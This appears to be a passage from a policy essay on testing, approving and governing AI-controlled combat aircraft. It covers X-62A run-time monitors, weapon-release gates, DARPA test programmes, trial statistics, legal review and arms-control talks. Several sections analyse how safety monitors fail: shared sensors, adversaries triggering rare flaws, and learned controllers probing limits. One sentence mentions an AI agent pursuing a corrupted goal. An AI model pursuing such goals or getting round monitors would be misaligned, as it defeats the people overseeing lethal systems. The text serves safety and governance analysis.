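radius = speed² ÷ (*g* × tan(bank angle))

At 500 knots and 60 degrees of bank, an aircraft's turn radius is about 2.1 nautical miles. If it is flying straight at a border, it has to start turning at least that far away, and earlier still to allow time to roll.

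In September 2024 a test pilot tried to make the X-62A break its limits in 14 test scenarios over five flights. In one, the monitor had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot flew it toward the ceiling and then the floor. Others added a boundary on the map, and some combined the boundary, the height limits and a limit on g-force. The aircraft stayed within its height limits and map boundary throughout. It exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. Near the height limits it also bobbed up and down as the monitor and the pilot's inputs counteracted each other.

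The results are impressive, and the small overshoots are as informative as the successes. Singletary and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the model, which treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind. In the turn above, a 50-knot wind towards the border would carry the aircraft about a third of a mile farther. Engineers can add a margin for this once they know the size of the error.

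Those tests used a human pilot and no weapons. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) covers a closer case, in which a related monitor supervised a neural network flying a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft. The mathematics is the same whether a person or a neural network gives the commands, but a network may push against a limit in ways no test pilot would think of, so flight tests with a learned controller would still be useful.

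### What the monitor must sense

A missile is either launched or not, so a monitor cannot blend a launch command with a safer one. It must instead block the launch unless every condition holds. This makes the monitor simpler than Guardrails in one respect, because keeping the weapon locked needs no backup manoeuvre.

To apply the limits on firing described earlier, the gate needs the aircraft's position, the point where the missile would arrive, the time of the pilot's clearance, the status of the link and any abort call. It also needs confirmation that the track is still the same object the pilot cleared. This is the hardest to establish, because it usually comes from the tracking software, which may itself be learned. The gate should therefore treat any break in the track as the end of the clearance, even though this will block some good shots.

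Shared sensors can undo much of the benefit of a monitor. Suppose the main software attempts an unauthorised release once in 1,000 opportunities, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those attempts. If the two fail independently, the aircraft wrongly releases a weapon once in a million opportunities. Now suppose both take their position from the same satellite receiver, and once in 10,000 opportunities jamming or deception throws the receiver off so far that both accept a forbidden shot. The rate of wrongful release rises to about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The monitor needs at least one position source that the main software does not use, such as an inertial system, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements.

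Even a monitor with perfect sensors could not judge intent. Two foreign fighters could have the same position, speed, heading and radar signals while one pilot means to attack the tanker and the other means to fly close, take photographs and go home. The monitor would receive the same data in both cases, so it would have to give the same answer, which would be wrong in one of them. More sensors would distinguish some pairs like this, but they could not detect a decision that a pilot has not yet made.

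A monitor cannot enforce the limit "Fire only at hostile aircraft", because it would have to judge whether an aircraft is hostile. An enforceable version is "Fire only at a track that a named person declared hostile in the last 30 seconds". The person judges whether the track is hostile, and the monitor checks that the person made the declaration in time.

### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The best public evidence on flying with learned controllers comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme. Its contractors began with simulated F-16 dogfights. In December 2022, less than three years after they began, they loaded their software into the X-62A and flew it over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

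Each controller went through several stages before it flew. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists software-in-the-loop simulation, in which the controller flies a simulated jet, then hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which adds real equipment, and further modelling. The order makes sense because each stage exposes faults that the previous one cannot, such as a delay in the flight computer.

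The dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, 2,000 feet takes a little over a second to cover. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI independently but did not have to during the dogfights. With so little time, they would also have relied on distance rules the team had set beforehand.

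Across 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Aerospace America reports that engineers often made changes overnight and loaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or in the air. They also swapped versions of the AI during the flights. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, describes engineers switching between two programmes' software on board in minutes. This is an excellent way to learn quickly, and the safety pilots made it reasonable, but it makes it hard to build up evidence about any one version.

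Even if all 21 flights had used the same software and no safety pilot had ever needed to step in, the 95% upper bound on the chance of needing one would be about 13% per flight. The software changed by nearly 5,000 lines a flight on average, so even that bound would not apply to the final version. The Air Force and DARPA have not disclosed how often the AI won, so outsiders cannot judge its skill either.

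In May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat while the AI pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight showed that officials were confident in the aircraft, but one more uneventful flight adds almost no statistical evidence that it will keep its limits.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* also pointed out that the X-62A had flown without real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The team has since addressed part of the first gap. Real sensors produce noise and false returns that a clean data feed leaves out, and in April 2026 an AI used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards airborne targets. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, counts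 27 intercepts in eight flights.

A second test that month, which bears more directly on the claim, included safety rules meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits its user had set. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that the test took place but gives no results, so the test cannot yet support an assurance case. The X-62 is due to receive a radar and modern data links next. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that autonomy tests have also begun on other modified F-16s.

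A CCA has no seat for a safety pilot. Someone on the ground or in another aircraft can send a stop order, but only while the link works. The X-62A's safety record is partly due to having a safety pilot aboard, so the run-time monitor has to do that job on the production aircraft.

### DARPA's attempt to score ethics

The tests described so far check whether an aircraft stays within limits. Another DARPA programme, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), aims to measure how ethically difficult a task is and how ready a system is to perform it. In December 2024 DARPA (2024) named seven organisations with contracts, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. They are developing ways to measure autonomous weapons, not the weapons themselves. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," said the programme's manager, T.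 J. Klausutis.

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the call for proposals, sets out a method to be carried out in two phases over 24 months. Teams break the Pentagon's five AI principles down into "observables", things a computer can record in a simulation, such as whether the system consulted a no-strike list or could still disengage. They generate many versions of a scenario and make them steadily harder, for example by cutting communications or adding deception. They also define "test ports", points inside the software where testers can read its intermediate steps as well as its final decision. The result is a set of Autonomy Readiness Levels, modelled on the scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity.

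DARPA also set targets for the measuring tool, which should be able to score 80% of scenarios in the first phase and 95% in the second. When testers vary a scenario slightly, the tool should return the correct level 68% of the time in the first phase and 95% in the second. At 68%, almost a third of those scores would be wrong, which is acceptable for a prototype but not for approving a weapon.

The most detailed public result is a benchmark from a team that includes Kitware, one of the seven contractors. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) divides the five principles into 135 observables and tests them on a small drone that searches an area for objects such as a mobile radar and reports what it finds, but carries out no attack.

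Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100. In the example for recognising vehicles, the difficulty rises with rain, fog, altitude and the number of hours from midday. The overall difficulty is the lowest of the ratings for these conditions, so one hard condition alone cannot produce a high score. Under this rule, a flight in the thickest fog at noon gets a difficulty of 10, the lowest in the table, because the hour is easy. This is cautious when the drone succeeds, but the score may be a poor measure of how hard the flight was.

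More strangely, in a worked example in the same paper, the drone's score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the checks it passed, and the share of checks passed appears beside the score as "confidence".

| Run | Check of difficulty 30 | Check of difficulty 50 | Check of difficulty 80 | Score | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passed | Passed | Passed | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | Failed | Passed | Passed | 50 | 67% |
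| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

If the drone had passed every check in both runs, its average score would have been 30. Failing the easiest check in the second run raised the average to 40. Diller and colleagues keep the two figures separate so that readers can see both successes and failures. That is a fair reason, but an official who compared two aircraft on the score alone could pick the worse one. Counting a failed check as zero would lower the second run's score to 0 and the average to 15.

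That flaw is easy to repair. A deeper objection is that rain and fog indicate how hard it is to see, not how hard it is to act rightly. A soldier who raises both hands in bright sunshine is easy to see but may still be hard for a machine to treat correctly. DARPA wants later scenarios to include harder moral problems, such as civilians close to a target or an enemy who feigns protected status. Teams can add these to the tables, but someone must then decide whether a surrendering soldier counts as 60 or 90, and no experiment can settle that. DARPA also hopes that testers may one day count ethical "false positives" and "false negatives" as they count errors in image recognition. This works when everyone agrees on the right answer, but when experienced officers disagree, the score will mostly reflect whose answer the designers chose.

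Adding scores together creates another problem, because it trades one value against another. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) simulates a weapon that is more likely to attack as its score for protecting its own side rises, and more likely to have permission as its score for proportionality rises. Such trading may help when choosing between lawful options, but it would be wrong for the claim about authority, because no amount of military usefulness should make up for a missing clearance.

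A programme can still borrow a good deal from ASIMOV. Its lists of observables and conditions can help testers find gaps in a test plan, and test ports would let investigators see whether a system held fire for the right reason or by luck. These tools would be less useful for a patrol in a crisis, since the call for proposals focuses on finding ground targets and its sample list of observables omits escalation. For now, a readiness level is better used to plan tests than to approve an aircraft.

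### How many trials are enough

The number in the claim, one in 10,000, decides how much testing it needs. By the formula used earlier for stop orders, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of *n* clean trials in a row falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

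A bound of one in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If testers see one failure, they have to add the chance of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is *np* ≈ 4.74, which raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

| Failures seen | *np* at the 95% bound | Trials needed for one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | about 47,000 |
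| 2 | 6.30 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | about 78,000 |

Testers have to choose the row before they start. Suppose they plan 30,000 trials, see one failure, and only then extend the test to 47,000. An aircraft whose true failure rate was exactly one in 10,000 would pass this two-stage test about 8% of the time instead of 5%. If engineers correct the fault that caused the failure, they have a new version, and the count of trials restarts at zero.

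A trial counts only if the aircraft had a real chance to fail. An hour of level flight with no target in range is not evidence that the gate holds. If only one trial in ten tests the gate, for example by letting the clearance expire just as the target comes within range, then only 3,000 of 30,000 trials count, and the bound is one in 1,000.

A rate of one in 10,000 may not be strict enough. The Air Force wants at least 500 of the first CCAs by 2032, according to Rogoway. If each met two such situations a week for 50 weeks a year, the fleet would face 50,000 a year, and that rate would mean about five unauthorised launches a year. To expect no more than one in ten years, the rate would have to be one in 500,000, and demonstrating that would take about 1.5 million trials without an unauthorised launch.

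At ten trials per flight, 30,000 trials need 3,000 flights, which would take more than 140 years at the ACE team's rate of 21 flights in a year. With a separate monitor, testers don't have to wait for the main software to make a mistake. They can feed unauthorised release commands directly into the real monitor on a bench, and at ten commands a minute, 30,000 take 50 hours. These tests strongly support one row of the assurance case, and the programme can use its flights for the rows that a bench cannot test.

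### Simulators, updates and opponents

As with the stop orders, the trials have to be independent and representative, and each of the usual shortcuts makes them less so.

Simulation can run many trials quickly, but only of situations its designers included. Suppose the simulator reproduces 90% of real encounters, and in the other 10%, perhaps because of an unusual reflection from the sea, the aircraft fails once in 100. The overall failure rate is then 0.10 × 0.01, or one in 1,000, which is ten times the bound that 30,000 clean simulated trials seem to support. Running another million would not reveal these failures; only comparison with real flights can. General White described the July missile shot partly as a way to check digital models against "actual data". One shot can correct a model of how a missile leaves the aircraft, but it helps little with rare events.

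Simulated trials may also be much less independent than they look. Suppose testers write 100 scenarios and run 300 slight variations of each, giving 30,000 results. If the variations make no difference, all 300 versions of a scenario pass or fail together, so the testers effectively have 100 trials and the bound is about 3%. Reports should therefore give the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs.

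When the aircraft's software changes, testers must decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour in situations the developers did not mean to change, so even a small update may have a large effect. Repeating every test after each update would be safe but would discourage useful corrections, and some officials already think testing takes too long. A separate monitor helps here too. If its code and sensors stay the same, its 30,000 bench trials remain valid when the flight software changes, and testers can concentrate on the connection between the two. This works only if the programme avoids adding features to the monitor, since every addition makes it harder to check and means the trials must start again.

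A failure rate estimated from random trials is least reliable against an enemy, because an enemy does not choose situations at random. Suppose that the aircraft mistakes an expired clearance for a valid one only when two particular radio messages arrive within a tenth of a second of each other. In ordinary flying this might happen once in 100,000 encounters. An opponent who discovers the flaw can send both messages every time, and the estimated rate will then be far too low, even though it was correct for ordinary flying.

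Testers need people who are trying to make the aircraft break its limits. The pilot who attacked the X-62A's limits for five flights is a good model, although that pilot could use only the stick and could not jam the receiver or forge a message. A stronger test would give a skilled team the design documents, the radio equipment and two months, and pay them for every unauthorised release they cause. If they cause none, the assurance case should state who they were, what they had and how long they tried. It should not estimate the probability of an unauthorised release from their failure, since a better team might succeed on the first day.

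### Why a perfect aircraft could still be part of an escalation

Testing an aircraft cannot show how a neighbouring state will react to it. Suppose the aircraft never fires without a valid order, never crosses its boundary and never misses a stop order. Commanders in one neighbouring state watch the patrol turn at the edge of its area every evening and conclude that it is routine. In another, a nervous commander sees the same turn on the night of a coup and orders an attack on the patrol. The aircraft's behaviour and test record are the same in both cases.

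Adding a simulated opponent does not remove the difficulty, because testers learn only how the aircraft performs against the opponents they have written. They cannot draw a random sample of foreign leaders under stress. Real crises are also not independent trials, because governments remember the last one.

A programme can still test the parts of the encounter it controls, such as how close the aircraft comes, how strongly it reacts to a manoeuvre and whether it moves away when a pilot stops responding. The assurance case should list "the other side will not take this patrol for an attack" as an assumption, along with the reasons for believing it, the official who accepted it and the deadline for reviewing it.

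## Approving the system, supervising it and agreeing rules with other states

Lawyers first have to establish whether the armed forces may lawfully use an uncrewed fighter. Someone in authority then has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough, and accept the uncertainty that remains after testing.

### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts one. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it is indiscriminate by nature, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. Few modern weapons fail these tests. For an uncrewed fighter, the harder question is whether its operators can use it lawfully on its planned missions. A reviewer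 might find its identification software good enough over open sea but not over a city, and approve the aircraft only for use over the sea.

About 175 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, Russia and China. The United States, Israel, India, Iran and Turkey are not. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law obliges these states to review their weapons anyway. The United States has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s, and Directive 3000.09 requires a review of autonomous weapons.

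Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and only a minority of states parties are known to have a regular review procedure. Outsiders can therefore seldom tell whether a review took place or was done well. Reviewers focus on the laws of war, so the official who approves the aircraft needs separate advice on escalation.

It can also be hard to say which components are part of the weapon. In September 2026 a group of government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts had required the parts to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari illustrates the difference with a military weather station.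 The station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the older wording the station was not part of the weapon. In a modern network, one radar may find a target, another may confirm it and a third may guide the missile, and these roles can change from hour to hour. Read literally, the looser new wording might require an Article 36 review of every sensor capable of joining in. Sari thinks it is unclear whether governments intended this.

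Without waiting for an answer, a programme can review every function whose failure could change which target the weapon hits, including software that only ranks targets.

### Software that changes after the review

The 1977 protocol does not say when a modified weapon becomes a new one. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft the experts were working from in December 2025, asked states to review any modification with a significant impact on how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The final version did not settle the matter. According to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, France listed reviews of modified systems among the missing elements. The American delegate said the group had needed more time to agree when and how such reviews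 should happen.

Until governments agree, each programme has to define "significant" for itself, and it is easy to do this badly. Suppose a team orders a new review whenever an update raises the share of harmless contacts wrongly flagged as hostile by more than half a percentage point. The reviewed version flags 1%. Five updates each add 0.2 points, so none triggers a review, but together they double the rate to 2%. In the earlier example of 10,000 contacts, the share of flagged contacts that are really hostile falls from 33% to 20%. The team should compare each update with the last version that lawyers reviewed rather than with the previous version, which would have triggered a review at the third update.

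Software that learns during a mission is a worse problem, because nobody can review a version that comes into existence after take-off. The December draft asked states to ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person involved, including through real-time machine learning. France also counted limits of this kind among the issues still to be settled. A programme can switch off in-flight learning, store the data and retrain the software on the ground. The aircraft would then adapt more slowly to an enemy's new tactics, which is a real disadvantage in a long war but matters little on a patrol.

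### An approval with limits

An approval should cover one aircraft configuration and one kind of mission. The example below uses illustrative figures for the tanker patrol described earlier.

| Item | What the approval states |
|---|---|
| System | One version each of the flight software and the monitor, one radar, one type of missile |
| Mission | Protecting tankers in the air; no ground attack and no jamming |
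| Conditions | A named patrol area 20 miles from the border, a working datalink and live data on civil flights |
| Authority to fire | A pilot clears one track for 30 seconds |
| Accepted risks | Up to one wrongful release in 10,000 opportunities; the assumption that the neighbouring state will not take the patrol for an attack |
| Signed by | A named general outside the programme, with any dissent from the lawyer or the test director attached |
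| Ends | After six months, or earlier if something listed as a trigger happens |

The general who signs the approval must be free to refuse, and so comes from outside the programme. An officer whose career depends on delivering the aircraft on time would find it hard to refuse. Attaching dissent to the approval also helps a later inquiry, because it records what the general had been told.

Approvals tend to stay in force after the facts behind them have changed, so the aircraft should enforce the expiry date itself. It already checks its software's digital signature at start-up. It can check the date then too, and keep the weapons locked if the approval has expired. An approval could lapse in the middle of a campaign because a busy staff forgot to renew it. A warning 60 days ahead would prevent most such lapses, and a more senior official could grant one short extension in writing.

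### What should trigger retesting or withdrawal

A programme that adds a new model, sensor or missile should repeat every test that the change could affect. A move to a new theatre can matter just as much, even if the software stays the same. The Patriot batteries in Iraq were using criteria meant for missiles worldwide, in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Before an air force moves its CCAs from the Pacific to the Baltic, it should run the identification software on recorded Baltic traffic.

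Other triggers come from experience with the system. One weapon release outside a clearance, one stop order that the aircraft receives but does not carry out, or the discovery that the other side can forge the pilot's messages should ground that software version at once. A rise in near misses is harder to interpret because the count will vary by chance.

Suppose a fleet has 400 encounters a month and one in 100 is normally a near miss, for an average of four a month. The programme could order a review in any month with eight or more. If nothing has changed, chance alone will produce such a month about once in 20 months. If the true rate has doubled, the fleet has about a 55% chance of reaching eight in a given month and about a 91% chance of doing so at least once in three months. Setting the trigger at ten would cut false alarms to about one in ten years, but it would also cut the chance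 of noticing a doubled rate within three months to about 63%. Eight seems the better choice if the trigger leads only to a review, though a commander might reasonably prefer ten if it grounded the fleet.

A count of near misses is useful only if people report them honestly. Pilots may stop filing reports if each one leads to a day of questions, which would make the figures look misleadingly good. Software can find most near misses in the flight logs without relying on reports, for example by searching for contacts that came too close or clearances that expired within a second of launch.

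### The first days after an incident

Suppose a CCA protecting the tankers shoots down a foreign patrol aircraft that had already turned for home.

The air force should begin by preserving the evidence. Investigators will need the sensor data, the messages between pilot and aircraft, the exact software version, the order, the approval and a recording of what the pilot's screen showed. Without the screen recording, nobody can judge what the pilot had reason to believe. If the aircraft is lost at sea, its own recorder may be lost too, so it should transmit a short log throughout the flight. Engineers should make sealed copies of the evidence before the supplier or the squadron examines it.

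Commanders also have to decide which other missions to stop. Grounding one squadron makes little sense if every squadron flies the same software. In the earlier example of a hidden flaw that made one encounter in 1,000 escalate, a fleet with 100 encounters a week would have about a 10% chance of another escalation each week it kept flying. Commanders would be prudent to keep every aircraft with the same version away from foreign aircraft until investigators have some idea of the cause. In open war the tankers may need the CCAs' protection, and a commander could keep the CCAs in the air as sensors and decoys with their weapons locked.

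If nobody ordered the shot, the government that fired needs to tell the other government quickly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* takes up AI policy expert Chris Meserole's argument that it would be exceedingly hard to calm a crisis after a military AI accident that looks like aggression. Governments usually resolve such misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on an explanation. With a learned system, the side that fired may be unable to explain the failure or promise that it will not happen again. It can still truthfully report what it has done since, such as grounding the fleet, which the other side can see.

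The public account takes longer, but it should have a deadline. The United States had still not published its report on Minab nine months after the strike. A reasonable rule would require a factual summary within 30 days and a full report, with classified passages removed, within six months. An investigator from outside the chain of command should lead the inquiry, because the officers who approved the aircraft may be among those at fault.

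Families should not have to wait for payment until officials agree on blame. The laws of war make a state liable to pay compensation for its violations where the case demands it, but they seldom give victims a court where they can claim it. States also pay without admitting a violation. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed but did not accept legal liability. A government could make a first payment within weeks, also without accepting liability. Families may suspect that the money is meant to replace an explanation, which it does not.

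### Separating the faults

Investigators can replay the incident in a simulator and change one thing at a time. In this example, the radar data reached the aircraft and the pilot's screen ten seconds late. The foreign aircraft had turned away, but the track still showed it approaching.

| Change made in the replay | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the radar data on time | Aircraft holds fire | The late data were a cause |
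| Keep the delay, but make the software reject data more than three seconds old | Aircraft holds fire | The design was also a cause |
| Keep the original data and software, but add an order not to fire at retreating aircraft | Aircraft fires | A better order would not have helped |
| Change nothing, and put 20 other pilots at the same screen | 17 clear the shot | The pilot did what most trained colleagues would have done |

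The second finding is more important than the slow datalink in the first row, because datalinks are often slow and a sound design allows for that. If only two of the 20 pilots had cleared the shot, the inquiry would have to examine the original pilot's training, fatigue and orders. The 17 approvals are even stronger evidence in the original pilot's favour because the 20 pilots know they are in a test and may be more careful than they would be on patrol.

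A single replay can mislead because a learned program may respond differently to tiny changes in its input. Investigators should therefore run each replay many times with slight variations and report how often the aircraft fires. Sometimes no single change prevents the shot, and they have to try pairs of changes.

Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, point to a more basic obstacle, which is that complex systems can behave in ways that nobody programmed or can readily explain. For example, an agent that helps manage a battle may start to pursue a corrupted goal. This raises Sparrow's worry again that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm. The approval record at least lets an inquiry examine whether the general who signed it was right, given the evidence available, to accept the known uncertainties for that mission.

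Criminal law covers fewer of these cases. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew of them, or should have known from the information they had, and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish them. An aircraft cannot commit a war crime, so the doctrine does not apply unless a person committed one. However, a commander who keeps sending out an aircraft after several reports that it fires at retreating contacts might be directly liable for the next attack. That would depend largely on whether the court required intent or accepted recklessness. Military discipline has a lower threshold, and a commander who ignored a trigger for withdrawal could lose a command without having committed a crime.

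### Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

A government can take all these measures on its own, but it cannot control how its neighbour reacts. The two governments can still agree in advance on how their forces will behave when they meet.

The best-known model is the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, after years of collisions and near-collisions between their navies. It prohibits simulated attacks on the other side's ships and aircraft and requires aircraft commanders to approach them with the greatest caution. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review complaints. Most of the rules do not need inspectors, and the agreement provides for none, because each crew can see and film what the other does.

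The agreement defines an aircraft as "manned", so it would not cover a CCA, just as it did not cover the Reaper lost in 2023. Removing "manned" would extend the agreement to CCAs, but the parties would also have to say who counts as the commander of an aircraft with nobody aboard.

Later arrangements are looser. In 2014, 21 Pacific navies adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, which provides standard signals and discourages crews from aiming fire-control radars at each other. The United States and China signed a non-binding memorandum the same year and added rules for encounters between aircraft in 2015. Compliance has been poor. In October 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts in two years, more than in the previous decade, while China blamed American patrols near its coast. Agreed rules let each side show that the other has broken them, but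 that does not help much when one side wants to frighten the other.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a version of the 1972 agreement for autonomous systems. The paper suggested it as one of several confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits on weapons. The others included talks between officials, more openness about how states test their systems, areas closed to autonomous systems, and a commitment to keep people in control of nuclear launches.

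Two air forces that often meet over the same sea might start with rules like these.

| Rule for uncrewed aircraft | How the other side could check it |
|---|---|
| Keep at least half a mile from its aircraft | Its own radar |
| Never aim a fire-control radar at its aircraft | Its own warning receiver |
| Have a person answer a radio call within 30 seconds | By calling |
| Lock the weapons if the datalink fails | It cannot |
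| Explain any shot within an hour and share an agreed part of the log within a week | It can time both, but it must trust the log |

Three of the five rules cover only behaviour that radar or radio can detect, not what is inside the aircraft. The fourth rule is almost impossible to check because a software update could remove the lock the day after an inspection.

Cryptography could help a little with the fifth. Each day, both air forces could give a neutral party a separate digital fingerprint for each part of their logs. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text. It reveals nothing about the contents, but changing even one character would produce a different code. Separate fingerprints would let the side that fired release only part of that day's log after an incident and show that nobody had edited it since. They would not prove that the aircraft had recorded the truth.

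An opponent could also exploit a published rule. If a CCA always gives way at half a mile, a hostile pilot can herd it away from the tankers it is protecting. Governments could publish the distance their aircraft will keep when approaching others, but keep secret how their aircraft respond when approached.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states say they should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, test systems throughout their life cycles and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate them.

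The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspections or penalties. The approval process described above would meet most of its terms, but a government could endorse it and do nothing at little risk. It is also unclear how much Washington still supports the declaration, as the June memorandum put more weight on fast deployment. For now it is mainly a list of good practices that allies can hold each other to, and it offers no reassurance about the countries whose aircraft a patrol is most likely to meet.

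### The November 2026 talks in Geneva

The UN process includes those countries. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) called on the government experts to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to their chair's summary, the report describes the weapons, sets out prohibitions and regulations drawn from humanitarian law, requires control and human judgment, and includes measures to reduce risk and provisions on accountability. In the December draft, the experts had also stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines and that states must have effective ways to investigate possible violations. France said in September that putting accountability into practice still needed work.

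The description of the weapons depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. It could therefore cover a CCA whose software includes a mode for choosing its own targets, even if the air force never switches that mode on. The U.S. Air Force's promise that only people will decide on weapon release concerns how it uses the aircraft, so an aircraft could fit the description even while the Air Force keeps its promise.

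Shortly before the text was adopted without a vote, the chair also said, according to a United Nations transcript, that a "specific group of targets" means a group the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category and it determines which objects fit, the system still falls within the description. An order to attack "those four fighters" therefore seems to identify a specific group, while an order to attack "any hostile aircraft in this block of sky" seems to give only a category. The chair did not say how the distinction applies if the four fighters scatter.

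Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the CCW's review conference to open negotiations on a rulebook, but on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) that Russia blocked formal negotiations among the convention's 128 parties. Campaigners also blamed the United States. Because the conference works by consensus, any one government can block a decision that most of the others want.

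Supporters of a treaty have good reason to be impatient. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argued in June that these weapons are already in use and that users will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining issues. Even so, the elements seem to have some value, because Russia, China, India and the United States have all accepted them, and before September these states had no shared description of the weapons they were arguing about.

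The elements have a larger gap on air patrols. The December draft mentions unintended engagements but not escalation, and it leaves encounters between rival aircraft to other agreements.

### The objections to binding rules

Russia told the September meeting that existing law applies in full to weapons that use AI, that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The first point is correct, and the second may be true of some systems. But the experts had just failed to agree on how existing law applies to an updated weapon, so the law leaves some questions open. If every state defines control for itself, a state could count a single approval given a week in advance as human control, and its neighbours would have no grounds to complain.

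India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different threats. This is a fair objection to a total ban, since a country under missile attack needs automatic defences. The objection is weaker against a rule on how close an uncrewed aircraft may fly to another state's aircraft.

Turkey went further and opposed any legally binding instrument. It also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. This reflects a worry familiar from other kinds of arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* cites critics who fear that inspections expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit. An opponent with a CCA's source code could look for a sequence of messages that makes it fire by mistake.

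Without the code, though, outsiders have little to inspect. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, but nothing comparable exists for software. The paper's closer parallel is the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members have failed for decades to agree on a verification system, partly because the same research serves civilian and military purposes and takes place in so many laboratories. A treaty that limited what a combat aircraft's software may do would probably have the same weakness. A government that obeyed it would have to take its rivals' word that they did too, and Russia or the United States could reasonably object to that.

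The American delegation proposed the smaller step of having states voluntarily tell each other how they carry out their legal duties for these weapons. India supported something similar. Such exchanges could reveal, for instance, that one air force locks its weapons when the link fails and another does not. Neighbouring states would want to know this before a crisis. The exchanges depend on honesty and would favour states with something creditable to report.

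Agreements about behaviour in the air avoid most of these objections, because states do not have to share source code or agree on a definition of autonomy. The American and Soviet navies reached such an agreement in 1972, while they were still preparing to fight each other. Two air forces could start now by agreeing on a shared radio frequency and a minimum distance between aircraft.
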